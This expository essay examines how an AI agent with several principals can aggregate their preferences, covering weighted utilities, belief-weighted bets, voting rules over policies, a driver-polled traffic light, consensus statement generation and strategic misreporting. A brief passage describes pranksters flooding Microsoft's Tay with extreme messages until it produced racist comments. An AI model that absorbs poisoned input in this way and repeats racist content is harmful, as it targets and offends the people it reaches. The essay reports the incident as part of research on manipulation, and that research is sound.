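A task that combines several changes can pass by three votes to two even if each change would have lost by the same margin on its own. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (2023) studies this danger, assuming that the issues are separable and equally important to each voter. A task should therefore combine steps that depend on one another and leave out anything that people can sensibly decide separately. If the agent writes the shortlist, voters need a way to split a task before they vote on it.

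Whole tasks can still undo one another. On a site like The Board, a proportional rule could give supporters of a plain design and supporters of a decorated one their fair shares of rounds, while the agent repeatedly built and removed the same features. The two sides would do better to divide the site, keeping some pages plain and decorating others, so that both designs could last. Users can't divide a robot this way because it has only one position at a time, so they have to take turns.

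## Combining goals instead of voting on each action

Principals can tell the agent their goals instead of voting on each action. Software then combines the goals, works out one policy and follows it. A robot controlled this way would go around an obstacle on one side or the other, because everyone scores a collision badly and the software compares whole routes. The main difficulties are then finding out what people's goals are and weighing them against one another.

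### Adding up what people want

The usual starting point is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain that it rests on two main requirements. Each person's preferences, and the agent's, must meet the standard conditions for rational choice under uncertainty, which allow a number called a utility to represent how good each outcome is. And if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the agent must prefer it too. The agent's utility for any outcome *x* must then be a weighted sum of the people's utilities:

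*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*x*) + … + *wₙUₙ*(*x*)

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because someone who didn't know which member of the group they would be should give each possibility the same chance.

Suppose ten users are steering the robot. Six give the left-hand route 10 points and the right-hand route 6, while the other four reverse those scores. Everyone gives a collision 0. If all users have equal weight, left totals 84 points and right totals 76, so the robot goes left. If the four had given left only 2 points, it would total 68 and the robot would go right, even though most users prefer left. A vote between the routes would not take into account how strongly users feel.

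Totals can't form a Condorcet cycle either. If plan A has a higher total than B, and B has a higher total than C, then A has a higher total than C. But the agent can still reverse its plans if it recalculates every day for people who differ in patience. To avoid this, it has to keep to its original policy or remember how the weights should change.

### When people expect different things

Harsanyi's formula also requires everyone to have the same beliefs about what will happen. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell worked out a replacement for when beliefs differ. They looked for a Pareto optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another, with each judging by their own expectations.

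Their example is a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets 30 points from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake in half, each gets 20 points. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 points, so both prefer this policy.

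No fixed weights would produce it. With equal weights, sharing scores 40 and giving the cake to one person scores 30, so the robot always shares. Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal agent must multiply each principal's weight by the probability that principal assigned to what the agent then observed. If two principals start with equal weights and assigned the observation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the ratio of their weights becomes 3 to 1. After ten such observations, it would be 59,049 to 1. The agent must also use each principal's own beliefs when estimating how well an action would serve that principal.

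This agent lowers people's weight when their predictions fail, whereas Legion lowers it when they disagree with the crowd. The agent does this because every principal agreed to the policy in advance, each expecting to be right, and not because accurate people deserve more.

Alice and Bob can't both be right, though. Whatever colour the cake is, the bet produces 30 points in total, while sharing would have produced 40. If red and green are equally likely, they each get 15 points on average from a bet they valued at 27. Critch and Russell assume that the principals already know one another's beliefs and still disagree. In practice, an agent could let people compare their evidence before it settled any bets, which would remove disagreements that came only from missing information.

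The losers may also refuse to accept the result. Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob would gain 20 points by persuading the robot to share after all. *Servant of Many Masters* acknowledges that the arrangement works only if the principals are still willing to uphold it after the bets are settled. It leaves to future work the case where they keep some control over the agent, as they do under continuous voting. Suppose seven of ten users gave a probability of 0.3 to what happened and the other three gave it 0.9. The three now have 56% of the weight, but the seven could vote to cancel the policy. A minimum weight for everyone would make the agent easier to accept, but it would reduce the gain that people expected beforehand.

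### Voting rules for whole policies

A weighted sum also depends on the scale each person uses. If the four users who prefer the right-hand route doubled all their points, left would score 108 and right 116, so the robot would go right instead of left. Watching how people behave doesn't reveal the correct scale, because doubling all of someone's points leaves their own best policy unchanged.

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, avoid the problem by using only the order in which each person ranks the policies. An agent with 243 possible states and six actions has about 10¹⁸⁹ policies even if it never acts at random, which is too many to list. The researchers therefore describe a policy by how often it would take each action in each state. All policies, including random ones, then form a solid shape in a space with many dimensions. A person's rating of a policy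 is the share of the shape's volume made up of policies they like less, which is the probability that they would prefer this policy to one drawn at random from the shape. Doubling all of a person's points doesn't change the rating, because the order stays the same.

Familiar voting rules can then work with these ratings. A Borda count chooses the policy with the highest total rating. Approval voting chooses the policy that the most people rate above some level, such as 90%. Max-quantile chooses the policy whose lowest rating from any person is highest. Alamdari and colleagues prove that there is always a policy that everyone rates at least 37%, however many people there are and however much they disagree.

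They tested these rules on a simulated inspector who can visit one of five warehouses at a time to prevent accidents. The principals cared about different warehouses and used different scales, so one principal's penalties for accidents could be 20 times another's. The table shows the Gini index of how well the principals did, averaged over ten versions of the problem. A value of 0 means all principals did equally well, relative to the best and worst policies for each of them.

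| Rule | Five people, one warehouse each | Ten people, random warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total utility | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Best result for the worst-off | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Approval (above 80%) | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Approval (above 90%) | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Maximising total utility gave almost no weight to one of the principals. But the comparison favours the new rules, because the measure of success, like the rules, disregards the scale of each person's utilities. If an accident would harm one person 20 times as much as another, the inspector should probably give that person's warehouse more attention. The rules avoid comparing people's utilities by treating everyone's range from worst to best as equally important, which is also a judgement about fairness.

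The ratings also depend on how the designer lists the actions. Suppose an agent has one button for left and one for right, and one person wants it to go left while another wants it to go right. Max-quantile makes the agent press each button half the time. If the designer adds a second button that also means left, more of the possible policies go left, so going left half the time ranks lower among them for the person who wants left. Max-quantile now makes the agent go left 71% of the time, although neither person's wishes have changed.

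For the warehouses, estimating the ratings from 500,000 random policies took under two hours, and each voting rule took less than ten minutes. Alamdari and colleagues say their approach needs better algorithms to handle more than thousands of people, states or actions. It also needs an accurate model of what each action will do, which a coding agent on a live website wouldn't have.

### A traffic light that polls drivers

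Some systems combine goals again at every step, so that people can change what they ask for. *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives* (Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo, 2023) describes a simulated traffic light where two one-way roads cross. Every five seconds, the approaching drivers vote on whether the whole junction should aim for fewer stops or shorter waits, and the software controls the lights.

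The software has a separate neural network for each goal, which estimates the future reward from keeping the present traffic light or switching it. A function called softmax turns each network's two estimates into positive scores that add up to 1. The software then multiplies each network's scores by its goal's share of the vote and adds the results for each action. Suppose 60% of drivers want fewer stops and 40% want less waiting. The network for stops scores keeping the light at 0.55 and switching it at 0.45, while the network for waiting scores them at 0.10 and 0.90. Keeping the light gets 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.37, and switching gets 0.63. The light switches because the choice matters much more for the minority's goal. The researchers also tested a majority version that uses only the more popular goal, which would have kept the light in this example.

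They ran each version 100 times at each of six levels of traffic, with half the drivers preferring each goal. A network trained only to reduce stops never changed the light, so drivers on one road waited forever. A network trained only to reduce waiting changed it constantly and caused many stops. Both voting versions did reasonably well on both measures, though the network trained for a single measure always did better on that measure. Proportional weights were generally better than majority voting.

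Korecki and colleagues also compared the proportional version with two networks that each pursued a fixed combination of the goals. In light traffic, voting did worse on both stops and waits than a network trained on the product of the two. In heavy traffic, voting matched the better of the two fixed networks on each measure, while each fixed network did poorly on one measure. A designer who knew how busy the road would be might therefore do as well without voting. But voting lets drivers change the balance between goals without retraining the networks. The simulation didn't test this fully, because each driver's preference was fixed and the vote changed only as different cars arrived.

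The problem of scale arises again in the softmax step, where the choice of unit could affect the result more than the votes do. If switching would save 0.1 minutes of waiting, the network's preference is 52.5% to 47.5%. If the designer measures the same saving as six seconds, the preference is 99.8% to 0.2%.

The networks predict the later effects of each action, which people voting on each change of the lights might not consider. But each network's forecast assumes that its own goal will also control every later decision. The forecast for stops assumes the light will stay the same indefinitely, even though drivers who want shorter waits will soon get it changed. Adding up the forecasts therefore doesn't produce the best plan for the combined goals. This may matter little for a traffic light, since each change is easy to reverse, but an agent choosing between two routes could end up following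 part of each.

### Writing a statement one piece at a time

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) aims to produce one statement that everyone in a group can accept, and treats writing it as a Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word.

Each person has a stand-in, a language model prompted with that person's written opinion. The more likely the stand-in would be to write a token, the higher the token scores for that person. Another copy of the model, given all the opinions, suggests possible tokens. The software then searches for the statement with the best score for the least satisfied person.

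Choosing the best next token each time would encourage vague writing. Suppose Ana and Ben each lose 1 point if a sentence opens with "Some people think", and another 4 points whatever follows. If it opens with "Raise the tax", Ana loses 1 point and Ben loses 3, but continuing with "only for large firms" loses Ana just 2 more and Ben 1 more. Software that scores only the opening chooses "Some people think", and both people lose 5 points in total. Software that also scores the continuations chooses "Raise the tax only for large firms", so Ana loses 3 points and Ben loses 4. Blair and Larson expect looking ahead to help by finding sentences that start controversially but then add an acceptable qualification.

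They tried two kinds of search. Finite lookahead examines continuations up to four tokens long, adds the first token of the best one, and repeats. Beam search keeps the four best partial statements at each step. They compared these with choosing the best of four complete statements, and with the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts group statements and revises them after criticism. The table shows the average perplexity for the least satisfied person across three questions, such as whether we live in a golden age of democracy. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is according to that person's stand-in, so lower is better.

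| Method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Finite lookahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four statements | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine, run with prompts | 9.67 |
| Habermas Machine, original statements | 15.69 |

Beam search directly optimised the measure that the researchers used to grade it, so this result is weaker evidence for search than it looks. In a second experiment, with different questions and another language model, they also asked GPT-4.1 to rank six methods on behalf of each person. Choosing the best of 50 complete statements did best for the least satisfied person, and finite lookahead did worst. Widening the search to keep eight partial statements instead of four made the results worse, probably because the software discarded promising statements before they were complete.

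The stand-ins are also imperfect. The researchers compared the stand-ins' scores with 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion and found a fairly low correlation, which rose when the model's input included more of each person's opinion. Better search can't correct these errors, and may be more likely to select statements that the stand-ins overrate. Blair and Larson recommend using the statements to inform a group's discussion rather than as binding decisions.

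They also describe a way to choose a statement at random that is fair to groups. Suppose 40% of the people could instead take a 40% chance of choosing the statement themselves, and get nothing the rest of the time. That trade would not make all of them better off, and the same is true for any other group offered a chance equal to its share of the people. This guarantee resembles the proportional rules for voting over many rounds, but the software has to compare every possible statement. Even with only two options for each of 50 tokens, there are about a quadrillion statements. The software can shorten the list by choosing several tokens at once, but that may remove the statement everyone would have liked most.

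### Exaggerating to get more

People who know how the software will combine their goals have a reason to misstate them. Suppose an agent sets a room's temperature to the average of what two people request. Ana wants 18 degrees and Ben wants 22, so honest requests give 20. If Ben asks for 26 instead, he gets 22. Ana can then ask for 10 to get back to 18, and so on until someone reaches a limit. If the highest request allowed is 25, Ana can get 18 degrees by asking for 11, even when Ben asks for the maximum.

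Researchers study this problem with assistance games, in which a robot acts for a person but has to learn what that person wants, often by watching them. With only one person, both sides gain if the person teaches the robot well. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extended the model to several people. In one experiment, a robot watched two people move around a small grid and inferred one set of goals from their combined routes. When the two had similar goals, the person being studied did better by being honest. When their goals conflicted, a computer program found a misleading route that worked better for that person.

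A second 2020 paper with the same main title, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues), explains why a better rule won't remove the problem. It applies a theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1978. Roughly, a procedure in which nobody can ever gain by acting strategically must limit the group to two outcomes, let one person choose, or pick at random between procedures of these kinds. Obeying one person drawn at random would qualify, and that is close to how anarchy mode worked in Twitch Plays Pokémon.

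Korecki and colleagues argue that their drivers had no reason to lie because they had only two options, which is convincing for a single majority vote. But an hour of traffic can have far more than two outcomes, so a driver who thinks several decisions ahead might still gain by voting for the goal they don't prefer.

Alamdari and colleagues expect manipulation to be difficult when software infers people's goals from their behaviour, because a manipulator would have to work out which actions would lead the software to the false conclusion they want. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues had already shown that this can be easy. For one common way of learning from demonstrations, their algorithm quickly finds the most useful exaggeration if the manipulator knows what the other people did. The algorithm was not designed for the rules in *Policy Aggregation*, which may be harder to exploit, but it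 shows that inferring goals from behaviour does not by itself prevent manipulation.

The researchers compare such exaggeration with what happened to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from the messages people sent it, and within a day pranksters had trained it to make racist comments by sending it large numbers of extreme messages, which they could do without penalty.

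The researchers propose that the robot learn from actions that have consequences for the people who take them. Someone who does their real work badly to mislead the robot then suffers the results of that bad work. The researchers prove that honesty is always the best strategy for people who care enough about these direct consequences. They also studied a vote among three people with three options. When only the robot's action mattered, a third of the possible preferences gave someone a reason to vote strategically. This fell to a ninth when the person's own choice also had consequences that they cared about as much as the robot's action.

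In the grid experiment, however, the strategic person became honest only after the weight on their own actions exceeded 100 times the weight on the robot's. People who care that little about what an agent does have little reason to steer it. The earlier paper has a version closer to live steering, in which people take turns controlling the robot before it acts on their most popular choice. If everyone values their favourite action at just under 0.5 and over 0.1 more than their next best, honesty is the best strategy once each person has had more than ten turns. For 100 people, that means over 1,000 turns before the robot makes one decision for the group.

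Even honest demonstrations can hide the best compromise. Suppose Ana values three actions at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, while Ben values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle action has the highest total, 0.8, but neither of them will demonstrate it because each prefers another action. The second paper suggests letting people benefit from an action only the first time they choose it, so that they then demonstrate their next-best choices.

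### Should combined preferences be the goal?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to making aggregate preferences the aim at all. People's stated preferences may not be the information the designer needs. Most users might enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, for example, but that doesn't settle whether it should. If most raters fail to notice some kind of discrimination, a model trained on their pooled ratings won't learn to detect it. People may also have no definite preference between very different options, in which case no single utility can represent what they want.

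Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards negotiated by the people affected, with different standards for different uses. Some people might have a veto. For example, copyright holders could block the copying of their work even if a majority wanted it. The proposal still allows asking people what they want, because the researchers accept that preferences are useful evidence of what people value.

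Defenders of aggregation can answer some of these points. *Policy Aggregation* doesn't need a common scale, but it still assumes that each person can compare every pair of policies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that optimising everyone's preferences would take too much computation and concentrate too much power. Both objections are strong against one system that plans for all of humanity, but much weaker when ten people share a robot.

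People may fail to agree on standards when they negotiate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that an AI system could follow standards people would agree to if they bargained, and that agreeing on principles should be easier than agreeing on how to rank every outcome. Where an AI system has little effect on other people, those who disagree can each use their own. But people would have to trust software that predicts a hypothetical agreement as much as software that infers preferences, and people who share one robot can't each send it a different way. Standards also leave many choices open. Everyone may agree that the robot must not hit the obstacle, but they still have to choose which side to pass it on.

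### What people have to trust

A computed policy is harder to check than a vote, which anyone can check by counting the ballots. People need to know whether the software correctly identified what each person wanted, correctly predicted the effects of the agent's actions, and found the best plan. Korecki and colleagues state that their method assumes people trust the rule that combines their votes. BeeMe's users had to trust their operators in a similar way.

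The software could make some of these checks easier by showing each person the goals it has inferred for them and letting them correct any mistakes. It could also publish its scoring method and let anyone submit a rival plan. Finding the best plan may be very hard, but a single better plan is enough to show that the software's choice wasn't the best. Outsiders would still have to trust the software's predictions or test them against the results of earlier rounds.

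Consent is also weaker when people state their goals only once, because they have to accept the software's interpretation of those goals. Recalculating the policy regularly would let people correct it, as live voting does, but could also bring back the reversals that a single policy was meant to prevent.

A group could instead let the policy run and vote only on whether to stop it. Whether the policy continued would then depend heavily on the majority required. In the example where seven of ten users made poor predictions and lost influence, those seven could cancel the policy under a two-thirds rule but not under a three-quarters rule. The three-quarters rule would also prevent them from cancelling a policy even if the software had misinterpreted what they wanted.
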